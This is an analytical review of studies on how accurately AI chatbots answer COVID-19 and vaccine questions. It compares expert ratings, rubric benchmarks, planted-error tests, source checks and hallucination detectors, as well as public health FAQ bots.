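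Two medical experts rated the answers on a five-step scale. An answer got the top mark of 5 if it was relevant and answered the question at least in part, or was clearly an attempt to. An answer that made sense but did not answer the question got 4, and one that did not address the question but gave some information about COVID-19 got 3. The two lowest marks were for answers that were hard to understand, off the subject or nonsensical. The average was 4.02, about the mark for a sensible answer that does not answer the question. No step required an answer to be true, so a false answer that addressed the question could earn 5.

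GPT-2's answer about transmission wrongly named wild birds as the animal hosts, listed mule deer among the birds, and gave the same sentence twice. Asked about vaccines and treatments, it wrote that "several drugs have been developed against COVID-19". The paper dates from June 2020, when doctors were still mostly trying out drugs developed for other diseases. It doesn't give the marks for these two examples, but answers to the transmission question averaged 4.2 and answers to the treatment question averaged 4.7, the joint highest of the twelve. The filter didn't prevent these errors, because it chose sentences for their closeness to the question, which is nearly what the scale measured.

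Training GPT-2 on the papers did not ensure that its answers matched them, because no step checked the answers against the papers. The list of birds would fit research on avian influenza, so the model may have combined a pattern from text about one disease with the name of another.

The two experts often disagreed. On a pilot set of 20 answers, the correlation between their marks was 0.39, where 1 would mean the marks rose and fell together perfectly. They discussed the differences and agreed on identical marks for all 20, then rated the other 220. The overall correlation was 0.52, but this includes the 20 agreed marks, so the correlation on the rest was probably lower. One expert ranked the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model, last of the four filters, and the other ranked it second. The paper's ranking of the filters, with BERT first at 4.23 and its biomedical variant BioBERT next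 at 4.10, therefore has little support.

### Half of all answers problematic, but fewer on vaccines

Tiller and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, assessed chatbot answers on a scale focused on harm. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek the same number of questions, ten on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), for a total of 250 answers. Two experts per topic rated the answers as not problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic.

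*Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts also looked for false balance, which means presenting scientific and unscientific claims as if the evidence for them were equal.

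They rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly so. Closed questions, which often had one correct answer, went much better than open ones, which usually called for a list. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, puts the highly problematic share at 32% for open questions and 7% for closed ones. Together with the counts in the press release, this implies 125 answers of each type:

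| Question type | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 51 (41%) | 34 (27%) | 40 (32%) |
| Closed | 75 (60%) | 41 (33%) | 9 (7%) |

Of the five topics, vaccines had the best results, with a mean z-score of −2.57, and nutrition had the worst, at +4.35. A negative score means fewer problematic answers than a random spread would give. Eickhoff reports that roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. If so, about two-thirds of the answers on the other three topics must have been problematic, and the overall figure of 49.6% is a poor guide to vaccine questions.

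A quarter of 50 vaccine answers is only 12 or 13, so the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 39%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 50 answers came from five chatbots answering the same ten questions.

There is less evidence on COVID-19 itself. In *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, the journalist Ariana Eunjung Cha reports Tiller's view that one Grok answer gave the impression of a scientific debate about the COVID-19 vaccines. The consensus is that the vaccines help protect against severe illness, hospitalization and death, so an answer that suggests such a debate could mislead even if every sentence in it were true.

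Some accounts of the results contain important errors. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, but Eickhoff gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were problematic to any degree. Eickhoff's version is more plausible, since the five chatbots together gave only 49 highly problematic answers. Cha writes that one in five of the wrong answers were dangerous, but one in five is the share of all answers that were highly problematic. Among the problematic answers, the share was two in five.

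The ranking of the chatbots is also weak evidence that some are better than others. Tiller and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality between them. Grok gave more highly problematic answers than expected by chance (p = 0.038), but if all five chatbots were equally good and the five tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one reaching significance at the 0.05 level.

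The researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots toward bad advice, such as how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. A good answer has to reject the premise, which chatbots often don't do. Cha cites a study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. BMJ Group concedes in its release that the approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Eickhoff replies that most people don't word health questions carefully, so the test may resemble real use. That is a fair point about people who already believe raw milk is healthy, but nobody measured how many users ask such questions. The 49.6% is best read as a failure rate on difficult questions.

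### No fabrications in eight conversations

Laily and colleagues (2026) collected answers in the same month and got a far more favorable result. Their study, *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (*JMIR Public Health and Surveillance*), is about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, so it bears on COVID-19 only by analogy.

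The researchers held two conversations each with ChatGPT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, a paid service for health questions. They introduced themselves as a 22-year-old man or woman and asked 21 to 24 questions per conversation. They found no invented studies or wrong figures, and no chatbot opposed vaccination. The milder faults they found were a few links to irrelevant pages and some answers that contradicted themselves. Claude, for example, wrote that no groups systematically had more problems with the vaccine, then listed groups who should avoid it.

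| | Tiller and colleagues | Laily and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine answers | 50 | 168 to 192, all on HPV |
| Source of the questions | Common queries and misinformation, worded to strain the chatbots | A questionnaire on conspiracy beliefs, and popular Google searches |
| Main test of an answer | Could it lead a layperson to harm or useless treatment? | Do its claims, figures and sources check out? |
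| Result | About a quarter problematic | No fabrications or wrong figures |

Both teams tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in February 2025, so newer models can't explain the difference. Sample size explains some of it. Laily and colleagues had more than three times as many vaccine answers as the other team, but these came from only eight conversations built on one set of questions. Even if 31% of such conversations contained a fabrication, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in eight. The study is good evidence that fabrication wasn't routine on this subject, but only weak evidence that it was rare.

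The wording of the questions also mattered, although both sets were difficult. One of the HPV questions asked whether the information about the vaccine's safety was real or fake, which a chatbot can answer with a health agency's standard rebuttal. The raw-milk question doesn't prompt such a rebuttal, because it assumes the myth is true and asks only for a quantity.

A later test also suggests that chatbots handle familiar vaccine myths well. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, published in July 2026, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths, each presented in two versions, one of them from a user convinced that the myth was true. The models rejected the myths in both versions, and medical experts rated the answers highly for accuracy and found no substantial misinformation. But the answers were hard to read,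 and they were more complex when the user believed the myth, even though these users may have the greatest need for plain answers.

The rating scales probably explain much of the remaining difference. Laily and colleagues asked whether someone who had had a life-threatening allergic reaction to the HPV vaccine should get it again. They report that no chatbot advised directly against it and that all recommended consulting a professional, which they counted as appropriate. However, they quote one Docus answer elsewhere that does say such people should not continue. A severe reaction to an earlier dose is a standard reason not to give another, so an expert looking for potential harm might mark down an answer that doesn't advise against it, even if the answer contains no false statement. Similarly, Grok's answer on COVID-19 vaccines could pass a fact check but fail a check for false balance.

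The two results are therefore compatible, since a chatbot that rarely invents facts about vaccines can still give misleading answers to a quarter of the questions that tend to elicit them. For the same reason, neither rate can substitute for the other, and neither is comparable with the multiple-choice scores that Siebielec and Raciborski recorded.

### Marking schemes written by doctors

For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, doctors wrote the grading rubrics and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 applies them, because experts can't reread thousands of answers every time a company releases a model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations with about 48,000 criteria.

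Each criterion in the rubric is worth a set number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn. In an invented example, a user with COVID-19 asks about treatment. An answer earns 7 points for telling the user to seek help if breathing becomes difficult, 5 for mentioning that antivirals work best when started early and 5 for asking about other medicines. It loses 6 for recommending antibiotics. An answer that does only the first two of these things earns 12 of 17 points, or 71%. It misses the other 29% because it didn't ask about other medicines, not because 29% of it is false.

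Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built a harder version, HealthBench Professional, for tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, lists these scores from the spring of 2026:

| System | Score |
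|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (running GPT-5.4) | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

Hicks and colleagues also had physicians write answers, each in their own specialty, with web access and no time limit. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product built around GPT-5.4, scored higher than the physicians. It also scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4 by itself, a much larger gap than the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5. A model's name alone is therefore a poor guide to the answers a service will give.

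OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company offered to free users from May 2026, with physicians. One group of physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with internet access but no AI. In 3,500 reviews, a second group compared these answers with those of several models. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy. They also found that it missed warning signs and failed to ask for necessary information less often than the physicians did. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. The result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that half of a current chatbot's health answers are bad, unless half of the physicians' answers were also bad.

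OpenAI also reports that the share of ChatGPT's health answers with at least one factual issue flagged by automated monitoring of real conversations fell by 71% in two months. The company doesn't give the share itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. With a billion answers a week, that would leave 29 million flagged answers a week in the first case and 2.9 million in the second.

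### Errors that a rubric does not cover

A rubric can detect only the faults that its writers thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by planting errors in answers. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests. A second model then inserted one error into each answer and left the rest unchanged where possible. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, fabricated evidence and missed contraindications. A grader scored both versions against the same rubric.

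The two versions often got the same score. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the score. In the invented example above, an answer that gave ten times the right dose of an antiviral would likewise keep its 71%, because no criterion mentions the dose. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 pairs from HealthBench, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the planted error would change a diagnosis or how someone managed the patient's condition. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

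Rubrics are better at telling true answers from false ones when their criteria name specific facts. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of true and false answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the true one scored higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest pairs, a detailed rubric achieved 0.79, where chance would give 0.5. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to 0.66 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error, or checking claims against retrieved documents, caught some of the planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

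HealthBench is far more demanding than the 2020 scale and includes criteria for accuracy. But it can miss a fabricated detail that nobody anticipated, for the same reason that Oniani and Wang's scale missed the detail about wild birds. A high score is good evidence that an answer covers what doctors consider important, but weaker evidence that everything else in it is true. The physicians in OpenAI's comparison had an advantage here because they judged whole answers and could notice an unexpected error if they knew or checked the facts.

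### Error counts for newer chatbots

Independent tests in 2026 mostly suggest fewer errors, but they are small and cover diseases other than COVID-19. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted answers about stroke care that contained unsupported false information. In October 2025, o3 had 9 such answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3 and GPT-5 had 2. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 1, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 had none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had none, but it made one critical mistake.

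Another test found large differences between chatbots available at the same time. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, covers questions about a wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers (18%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four such answers out of 11, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none out of 11. No answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. A chatbot that errs 24% of the time would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 11 answers, so the two zeros are encouraging but far from proof of reliability.

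*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues of older models, including GPT-4o. On questions from patients seeking medical advice, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), and 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe. The wrist study's 18% is lower, but the two studies' questions and definitions differ too much to measure the improvement. Different parts of an answer have also improved unevenly. In the rosacea test, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 still fabricated a substantial share of their references.

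Advice about symptoms is harder to rate than facts about a virus, because the right answer depends on the person asking. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of respiratory questions, points out that correct background information can accompany unsafe advice if a model misses a warning sign. Cough and breathlessness can come from a mild infection or respiratory failure. A chatbot could accurately describe the usual course of COVID-19 to someone struggling to breathe but miss that warning sign, and a rater who checked only the facts would find no error.

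## Checks of answers against their sources

A source check can catch invented details that expert ratings and rubrics miss. The checker takes each claim in the answer and looks for the text meant to support it. The checker doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, so a program or a careful layperson can do much of the checking.

### One claim at a time

The checker splits the answer into individual claims, finds the source the answer cites (or the passage the system gave the model), and then judges whether each claim follows from that text.

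In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how soon COVID-19 symptoms appear. It cites the CDC page on symptoms and answers: "Symptoms appear 2 to 14 days after exposure. They usually appear sooner with Omicron than with Delta. In a study of 3,870 bus drivers, smokers developed symptoms two days earlier than non-smokers." Suppose the page contains nothing about variants or smokers, and the study never took place.

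| Claim | On the cited page? | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms appear after 2 to 14 days | Yes | Yes | Supported |
| They appear sooner with Omicron than with Delta | No | Yes | True but unsupported |
| A study of 3,870 bus drivers found a difference for smokers | No | No such study exists | Fabricated |

Checking the page distinguishes the first claim from the other two, but distinguishing the second from the third takes a wider search. That search would find published incubation periods for Omicron and Delta but no study of bus drivers. Failing to find a study doesn't prove that it was fabricated, because a real study can be hard to find.

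The result also depends on whether the checker counts single claims or whole answers. Here, one claim in three is supported, but the answer as a whole fails because one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported and the errors are independent, 77% of answers with five claims pass, and 60% of answers with ten. A chatbot that writes longer answers will therefore score worse when whole answers are counted, even if its claims are just as well supported.

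Splitting an answer can introduce errors, such as reducing "antivirals help if people start them early" to "antivirals help". The checker also needs a rule on how strict to be. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an automatic checker partly on summaries whose exact figures they had replaced with vague ones, such as "nearly 4,000 people" for 3,900. They regard such summaries as plausible but not strictly faithful. Changing "14 days" to "two weeks" loses nothing, but changing "2 to 14 days" to "a few days" could lead a patient to stop watching for symptoms too soon.

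### Working links, unsupported claims

Researchers at Stanford University automated these steps for medical answers in a program called SourceCheckup, which they described in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reports on an earlier round of tests, which covered five leading models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models gave many web addresses that did not exist. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, did not have this problem.

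But up to 30% of that version's statements had no support in any source it provided, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. If 30% of statements had been unsupported and spread at random, 83% of five-statement answers would have contained at least one. Unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them.

Many of the unsupported statements may be true, so the 30% is not an error rate. But a user who clicked on the links would often not find the statement there. These models are also several generations old.

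Washington and Yilma, in *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, describe a smaller test at KFF, a US health policy organization. In November 2023, Yilma asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot (the last two under their earlier names) whether 11 false claims were true. She repeated the questions in March and August 2024. When asked about the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had caused thousands of deaths in otherwise healthy people, ChatGPT replied that trials and real-world data showed far more benefit than risk, but it did not identify any of the trials or data.

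Gemini and Copilot cited specific studies. Gemini usually gave no links and sometimes got details of the studies wrong. Copilot gave links, but some led to other people's summaries instead of the studies themselves. A wrong detail is harder to catch without a link, because the reader has to find the study first.

The answers improved over time. In the first test, ChatGPT said the effectiveness of ivermectin against COVID-19 was still under debate. By 2024, it was labeling more of the claims false and naming health agencies on a wider range of topics. Washington and Yilma caution that the results reflect one user's experience and can't be generalized. They also don't give counts, so readers can't tell from the test how often these faults occurred.

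Gemini's citations did much better in *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament* (2025), a test on knee injuries. Gemini cited and linked to 25 articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and 23 of them supported its claims. Of the other two, one did not support the claim, and one contained a hypothesis that Gemini presented as a finding. With only 25 citations, the true rate of support could plausibly be from 74% to 99%. None of the 25 articles was part of the evidence for the two professional guidelines that the researchers used for comparison, so a citation can support a claim without being the evidence that specialists rely on.

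### Unsupported answers on COVID-19 papers

*RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) measured how often models add unsupported material when answering questions from COVID-19 papers. The benchmark contains 100,000 examples from twelve question sets, including COVID-QA. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku each answered the COVID-19 questions using four short passages per question. GPT-4 then marked which sentences in each answer the passages supported, and an answer failed if any sentence was unsupported.

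By this count, 16% of the COVID-19 answers were unsupported, compared with about 1% for legal contracts and for two sets of financial reports. The test conditions made such errors more likely. Friel and colleagues wanted a varied set of answers, so they did not explicitly tell the models to keep to the passages, and they used a setting that makes word choice more random. Both models were also inexpensive and are now long out of date.

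GPT-4's labels are another source of uncertainty. They matched human labels on 93% of answers, but those answers were about a Jeep owner's manual. If GPT-4 also mislabeled 7% of the COVID-19 answers, and all the mistakes went in the same direction, the true share of unsupported answers could be as low as 9% or as high as 23%.

*RAGBench* also measures completeness, the share of the relevant text that an answer uses, because checking whether claims are supported doesn't detect omissions. For example, an answer that gives a drug's dose correctly but leaves out the passage's warning about kidney disease contains no unsupported claim. An answer that uses three of four relevant sentences has a completeness of 75%. The measure gives every relevant sentence equal weight, so the score doesn't show whether the answer left out the warning or a minor detail.

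### Can a program catch the errors?

A service can't pay people to check every answer, so developers have built automatic detectors of unsupported answers. Friel and colleagues tested four on the COVID-19 answers. They measured how often a detector ranked a randomly chosen unsupported answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would score 0.5. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, and two widely used toolkits, RAGAS and TruLens, scored 0.58 and 0.62. The best detector, at 0.77, was a model with only 400 million parameters that the team had trained on other answers from the benchmark.

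Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) reported much higher scores in *Lynx*. They built the Lynx detector on Llama 3 and tested it on HaluBench, a set of 15,000 examples that they compiled. For the COVID-19 part, they took 1,000 questions from COVID-QA, kept the gold answer for 500, and had GPT-4o slightly alter the other 500 answers so that they conflicted with the text. Another part, RAGTruth, contains 900 answers written by language models, including 160 that people had marked as containing unsupported material.

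| Detector | Accuracy, COVID-QA (planted errors) | Accuracy, RAGTruth (models' own errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Lynx, 70 billion parameters | 97.5% | 80.2% |
| Lynx, 8 billion parameters | 96.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| RAGAS | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 50.7% |
| Approving every answer | 50.0% | 82.2% |

The last row is calculated from the number of examples. On RAGTruth, Lynx was less accurate than a program that approves every answer. Accuracy is a poor measure when most answers are fine, because such a program scores well but catches no errors. Still, the special training that raised Llama's score by 12.5 points on planted COVID-19 errors lowered it by 3.6 points on errors that models had made themselves.

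Lynx had an advantage on the COVID-19 part because a quarter of its 2,400 training examples came from COVID-QA, and GPT-4o had introduced errors into half of those in the same way as in the test. Lynx may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's alterations in particular. GPT-4o was also judging answers that it had altered itself.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The paper lists "rRT-PCR test" as a hallucinated answer to a question about which test can diagnose COVID-19, although the accompanying passage describes that test. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, excluded RAGTruth and one other part of HaluBench because of widespread labeling errors. These errors may account for some of the low scores on RAGTruth.

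Sardana kept the COVID-19 part, left Lynx out of that comparison because of its training, and concluded that the best of the other detectors were reliable there. Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model came first, and Cleanlab also hosts the study's code. The errors were again planted. The RAGAS results are the best evidence that planted errors are easier to catch, because both teams tested it on COVID-QA material. It got 75% right on planted errors but scored only 0.58, close to chance, on errors that models had made. The two measures are not identical, and the versions may have differed.

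How much this matters in practice depends on how common unsupported answers are. Suppose 160 of a service's 1,000 answers are unsupported, the same share as in *RAGBench*. The table compares two detectors, each equally accurate on supported and unsupported answers.

| Detector's accuracy | Unsupported answers caught | Unsupported answers missed | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 152 | 8 | 42 |
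| 75% | 120 | 40 | 210 |

With the weaker detector, nearly two in three flags would be false alarms, so a service that withheld every flagged answer would withhold more good answers than bad ones.

### When the answer is not in the passages

The system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another test, the researchers could partly see where its words came from. The system had to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway using retrieved passages. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the first word of that title, but after that no passage mattered much more than another. BART completed the title when the researchers gave it the words "The Sun" and no passages, so the passage had prompted the title and the parameters supplied the rest.

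Adding remembered details to retrieved text does no harm when the subject is a famous novel. But a health service could do the same with a drug, taking its name from a retrieved page and completing the sentence with a dose from memory. A citation at the end of the sentence would appear to cover both. The dose might be right, but the reader would have no reason to suspect that it came from somewhere else.

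In a quiz that doesn't penalize errors, 11.8% is a clear gain over an extractive reader's zero. But 88.2% of those answers did not match a gold answer, so abstaining would score higher if a wrong answer lost more than about 13% of the points a right one earned. If about a quarter of the answers that failed exact match were right, as in Roberts and colleagues' sample, the share of right answers would rise to roughly 35%, which is still far too low for a question about whether two medicines are safe together.

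Current models know much more than BART did, so they would get more of these questions right. Deleting everything unsupported can also remove useful advice. If someone mentions chest pain while asking about incubation, the retrieved page may not mention it, and the most useful sentence in the answer would be the unsupported advice to get help immediately. A service could allow such additions but label them as not coming from the cited page.

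Overall, a language model makes things up less often when it is given retrieved text. When people compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, they found the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and the clue from the language model BART alone more factual in 7.1%.

### Faithful to a bad source

Ravi and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, even when the answer is wrong or the text is irrelevant to the question. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model sticks to its documents, but a score of 97.5% on that test is not evidence that the answers are true.

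A well-known example of a bad source from the pandemic is a study that *The Lancet* published in May 2020, which linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among COVID-19 patients. The journal retracted it in June, after three of the four authors said they could no longer vouch for the data. A system that found the paper and reported its death rates accurately would pass every check described so far, because the link would work, the study would exist, and the figures would match. Retraction notices are usually separate documents, so a search can return the paper without the notice.

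Preprints, which researchers post before a journal has reviewed them, pose a similar problem. CORD-19 included many of them, and a preprint's figures can change before publication. If they do, an answer that cites the first version is supported by a real document, but one that has since been corrected.

Unlike an extractive reader, a generator could in principle use what it learned in training to reject a bad passage. But *RagChecker* (2024), which tested eight retrieval-augmented systems across ten subjects, found that open models that were faithful to their passages tended to rely on them uncritically. Training a model to stick to its text reduces fabrication but may also make it more likely to repeat a retracted finding.

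A model that answers from memory can have the same problem, because it may have learned from the retracted paper, from news reports about it, and from the retraction. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on patient information, reports that inaccuracies in source material carry over into models' answers, and that models often gave no references unless users asked for them.

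A developer can prevent some of these errors by checking the collection against lists of retracted papers, attaching each retraction notice to its paper, and labeling preprints so that the label appears in the answer. A detector can't catch them because its only inputs are the answer and the passage, which don't show whether a journal has withdrawn the paper.

### Search and citations by 2026

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Web search has helped most with the first, because a chatbot can link to pages it has just retrieved instead of inventing addresses. In the Stanford test, the version with search invented none.

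Search also seems to make answers more accurate. In *Vaccine information*, Finnegan (2025) interviewed Marcos Fernández-Pichel, whose team found that 10% to 15% of language models' answers to health questions were inaccurate. When the team added web search results, smaller free models matched or beat the best systems. These findings concern whether the answers were correct, rather than whether they matched their sources.

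Progress on the second question is less complete. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, report that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when that text is relevant. One response is to build the check into the system, as in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), which aims to trace each claim in a long answer to a source and correct it if necessary. Developers will need to keep updating their detectors, because one trained on the mistakes of older models may miss those of newer ones. Patronus AI says that Lynx, which it made, is no longer available as a product.

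Many answers still don't give users enough information to check them. In the Polish vaccine test of March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski also asked an open question about where to find credible information. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek named suitable organizations but did not link to their pages. Even with a link, a user has to open the page, find the passage and understand it, and few people will do that for every claim in a long answer.

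The third question, adequacy, depends on the type of study, its date, the patients it covered and who published it. Restricting a system to clinical sources should help but does not guarantee better answers. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports on a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which general versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude outperformed two tools that draw only on clinical sources, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. The company behind OpenEvidence disputes the study's methods and accuses the researchers of bias. If the result holds up, the choice of model can matter more than the choice of sources, because a weak model can pick the wrong passage from excellent sources or misread the right one.

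## Public health answer services in use

Most chatbots that health bodies ran during the pandemic were FAQ bots, which return answers people wrote in advance, so they could not invent a study. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 systematic review, identified six vaccine chatbots. Only one could compose its own replies. Two others could interpret typed questions but not compose replies, one used only fixed rules, and the last two were simulated in experiments.

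### Checked answers in Colorado and California

Zhou, Silvasstar and colleagues built a bot to answer questions about COVID-19 and the vaccines, working with five Colorado health care systems whose patients were mostly uninsured. AJMC, a journal on managed care, summarizes their pilot study. The team first listed 51 "intents", or things people might want to know. Crowdsourcing participants then suggested at least 18 ways of asking about each, or at least 918 example questions in all. The team prepared answers in English and Spanish and checked them against sources that included CDC, WHO, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *The New York Times* and the state health department.

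Software of this kind usually gives each intent a probability and returns the answer to the most probable one. In an invented example, a user asks, "Can I get the shot if I've had COVID?" The software gives 0.46 to the intent "Can I get COVID from the shot?", which has nearly the same words, and 0.38 to the right one. The bot replies, "No. The vaccines contain no live coronavirus." The stored answer is true, but the user will probably read the "No" as advice against vaccination. With a minimum probability of 0.5, the bot would have asked the user to reword the question. Editors can also make such misreadings less likely by writing answers that restate the question, such as "The vaccine cannot give you COVID".

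The Colorado bot ran from April 2021 to March 2022, and 2,479 people asked it 3,994 questions. Its accuracy, presumably the share of questions it matched to the right answer, rose from 54.0% at the start to 91.1% at the end and averaged 74.8%. If that average covers all the questions, the bot answered about 1,000 of them wrongly. Boosters were the most common subject, with 648 questions, although US regulators had not authorized any when the bot started. The team added intents as new questions came in and revised the answers when guidance changed. It issued 55 versions of the text-message bot, about one every six days. The bot reached 91.1% while people were constantly updating it, and its accuracy would probably have fallen if they had stopped.

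According to *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot*, the final version of Belgium's VaccinChat learned from 12,883 questions, each matched to one of 181 answers, an average of 71 questions per answer. A longer list of answers covers more of what people ask, but it also gives the software more wrong answers to choose from.

Government Technology's *California’s Chatbot Joins Fight Against COVID-19 Misinformation* describes a WhatsApp bot that California's health department built in about a month with Meta, the app's owner. Users chose a topic from a menu in English or Spanish, such as appointments or vaccine safety, and the bot supplied information from the state's vaccination website. The menu avoided errors in interpreting users' questions. The state planned to update the bot about every two weeks, so new guidance could be missing for nearly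 that long.

People could also type questions that nobody had programmed, and a spokesperson for the state's vaccination campaign said that the chatbot "tries to answer to the best of its ability". It's unclear whether the chatbot picked the nearest stored answer or composed a new one. The health department had at least checked the stored answers, even if the nearest one answered a different question.

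### Finding the right stored answer

In *COUGH*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested how well software could find the right answer in a much larger collection. They gathered 15,919 question-and-answer items from 55 websites, including those of the CDC and WHO. Annotators reworded questions from the collection to produce 1,236 test queries. Other annotators rated about 32 candidate items per query from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (a match), with at least three ratings for each item. An item counted as right if its average rating was 3 ("useful") or higher. The test left out foreign-language items and forum posts, leaving about 7,100 items to search.

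The main measure was precision at five, the share of the first five results that are right. If a user asks whether children should wear masks, and two of the first five results help answer that, precision at five is 40%. Precision at one counts only the top result. The table gives both measures for several methods, including BM25, the word-counting formula that Tang and colleagues had used as a baseline.

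| Method | What it compared with the query | Precision at one | Precision at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Stored questions | 60.4% | 43.7% |
| BM25 | Stored answers | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| BERT | Stored questions | 63.8% | 46.0% |
| BERT | Stored answers | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the collection | Stored answers | 52.0% | 37.1% |
| Three scores combined | Both | 69.7% | 48.8% |

The best method combined BM25 and BERT scores for the stored questions with a fine-tuned BERT score for the stored answers. Its precision at five was 48.8%, so on average fewer than half of the first five results were useful. Part of that shortfall may come from the measure itself, since even a perfect method can reach only 60% on a query with three useful items. Precision at one doesn't have this limit, and it better reflects a chatbot that gives a single reply. The best method's first result was not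 useful for about three queries in ten.

Matching a query to stored questions worked much better than matching it to stored answers. Questions about masks usually resemble each other, while the answers averaged 114 words and often covered other subjects too. But a method that ignores the answers can miss useful ones. For the query "Are COVID-19 antibody tests accurate?", annotators approved an item whose answer explains that the tests have "limited ability" to diagnose the disease. One version of BERT ranked it 26th. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model failed to infer that limited ability means poor accuracy. A simpler explanation is that this version compared the query only with the stored question, which asked whether to get an antibody test, so its input did not include the words "limited ability".

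In some respects the test was easier than real use. The queries were mostly well spelled, and because they were rewordings of stored questions, a good match nearly always existed. The researchers excluded the 35 queries for which annotators had found no useful item. If a bot had answered those too, its precision at one would have dropped from 69.7% to 67.7%. But people who ask a health service about something new need it to abstain, and the test didn't measure that. The test was harder than real use in another respect, because a bot with 51 intents has far fewer similar items to confuse. The models also date from 2020, and current ones would very probably match questions better.

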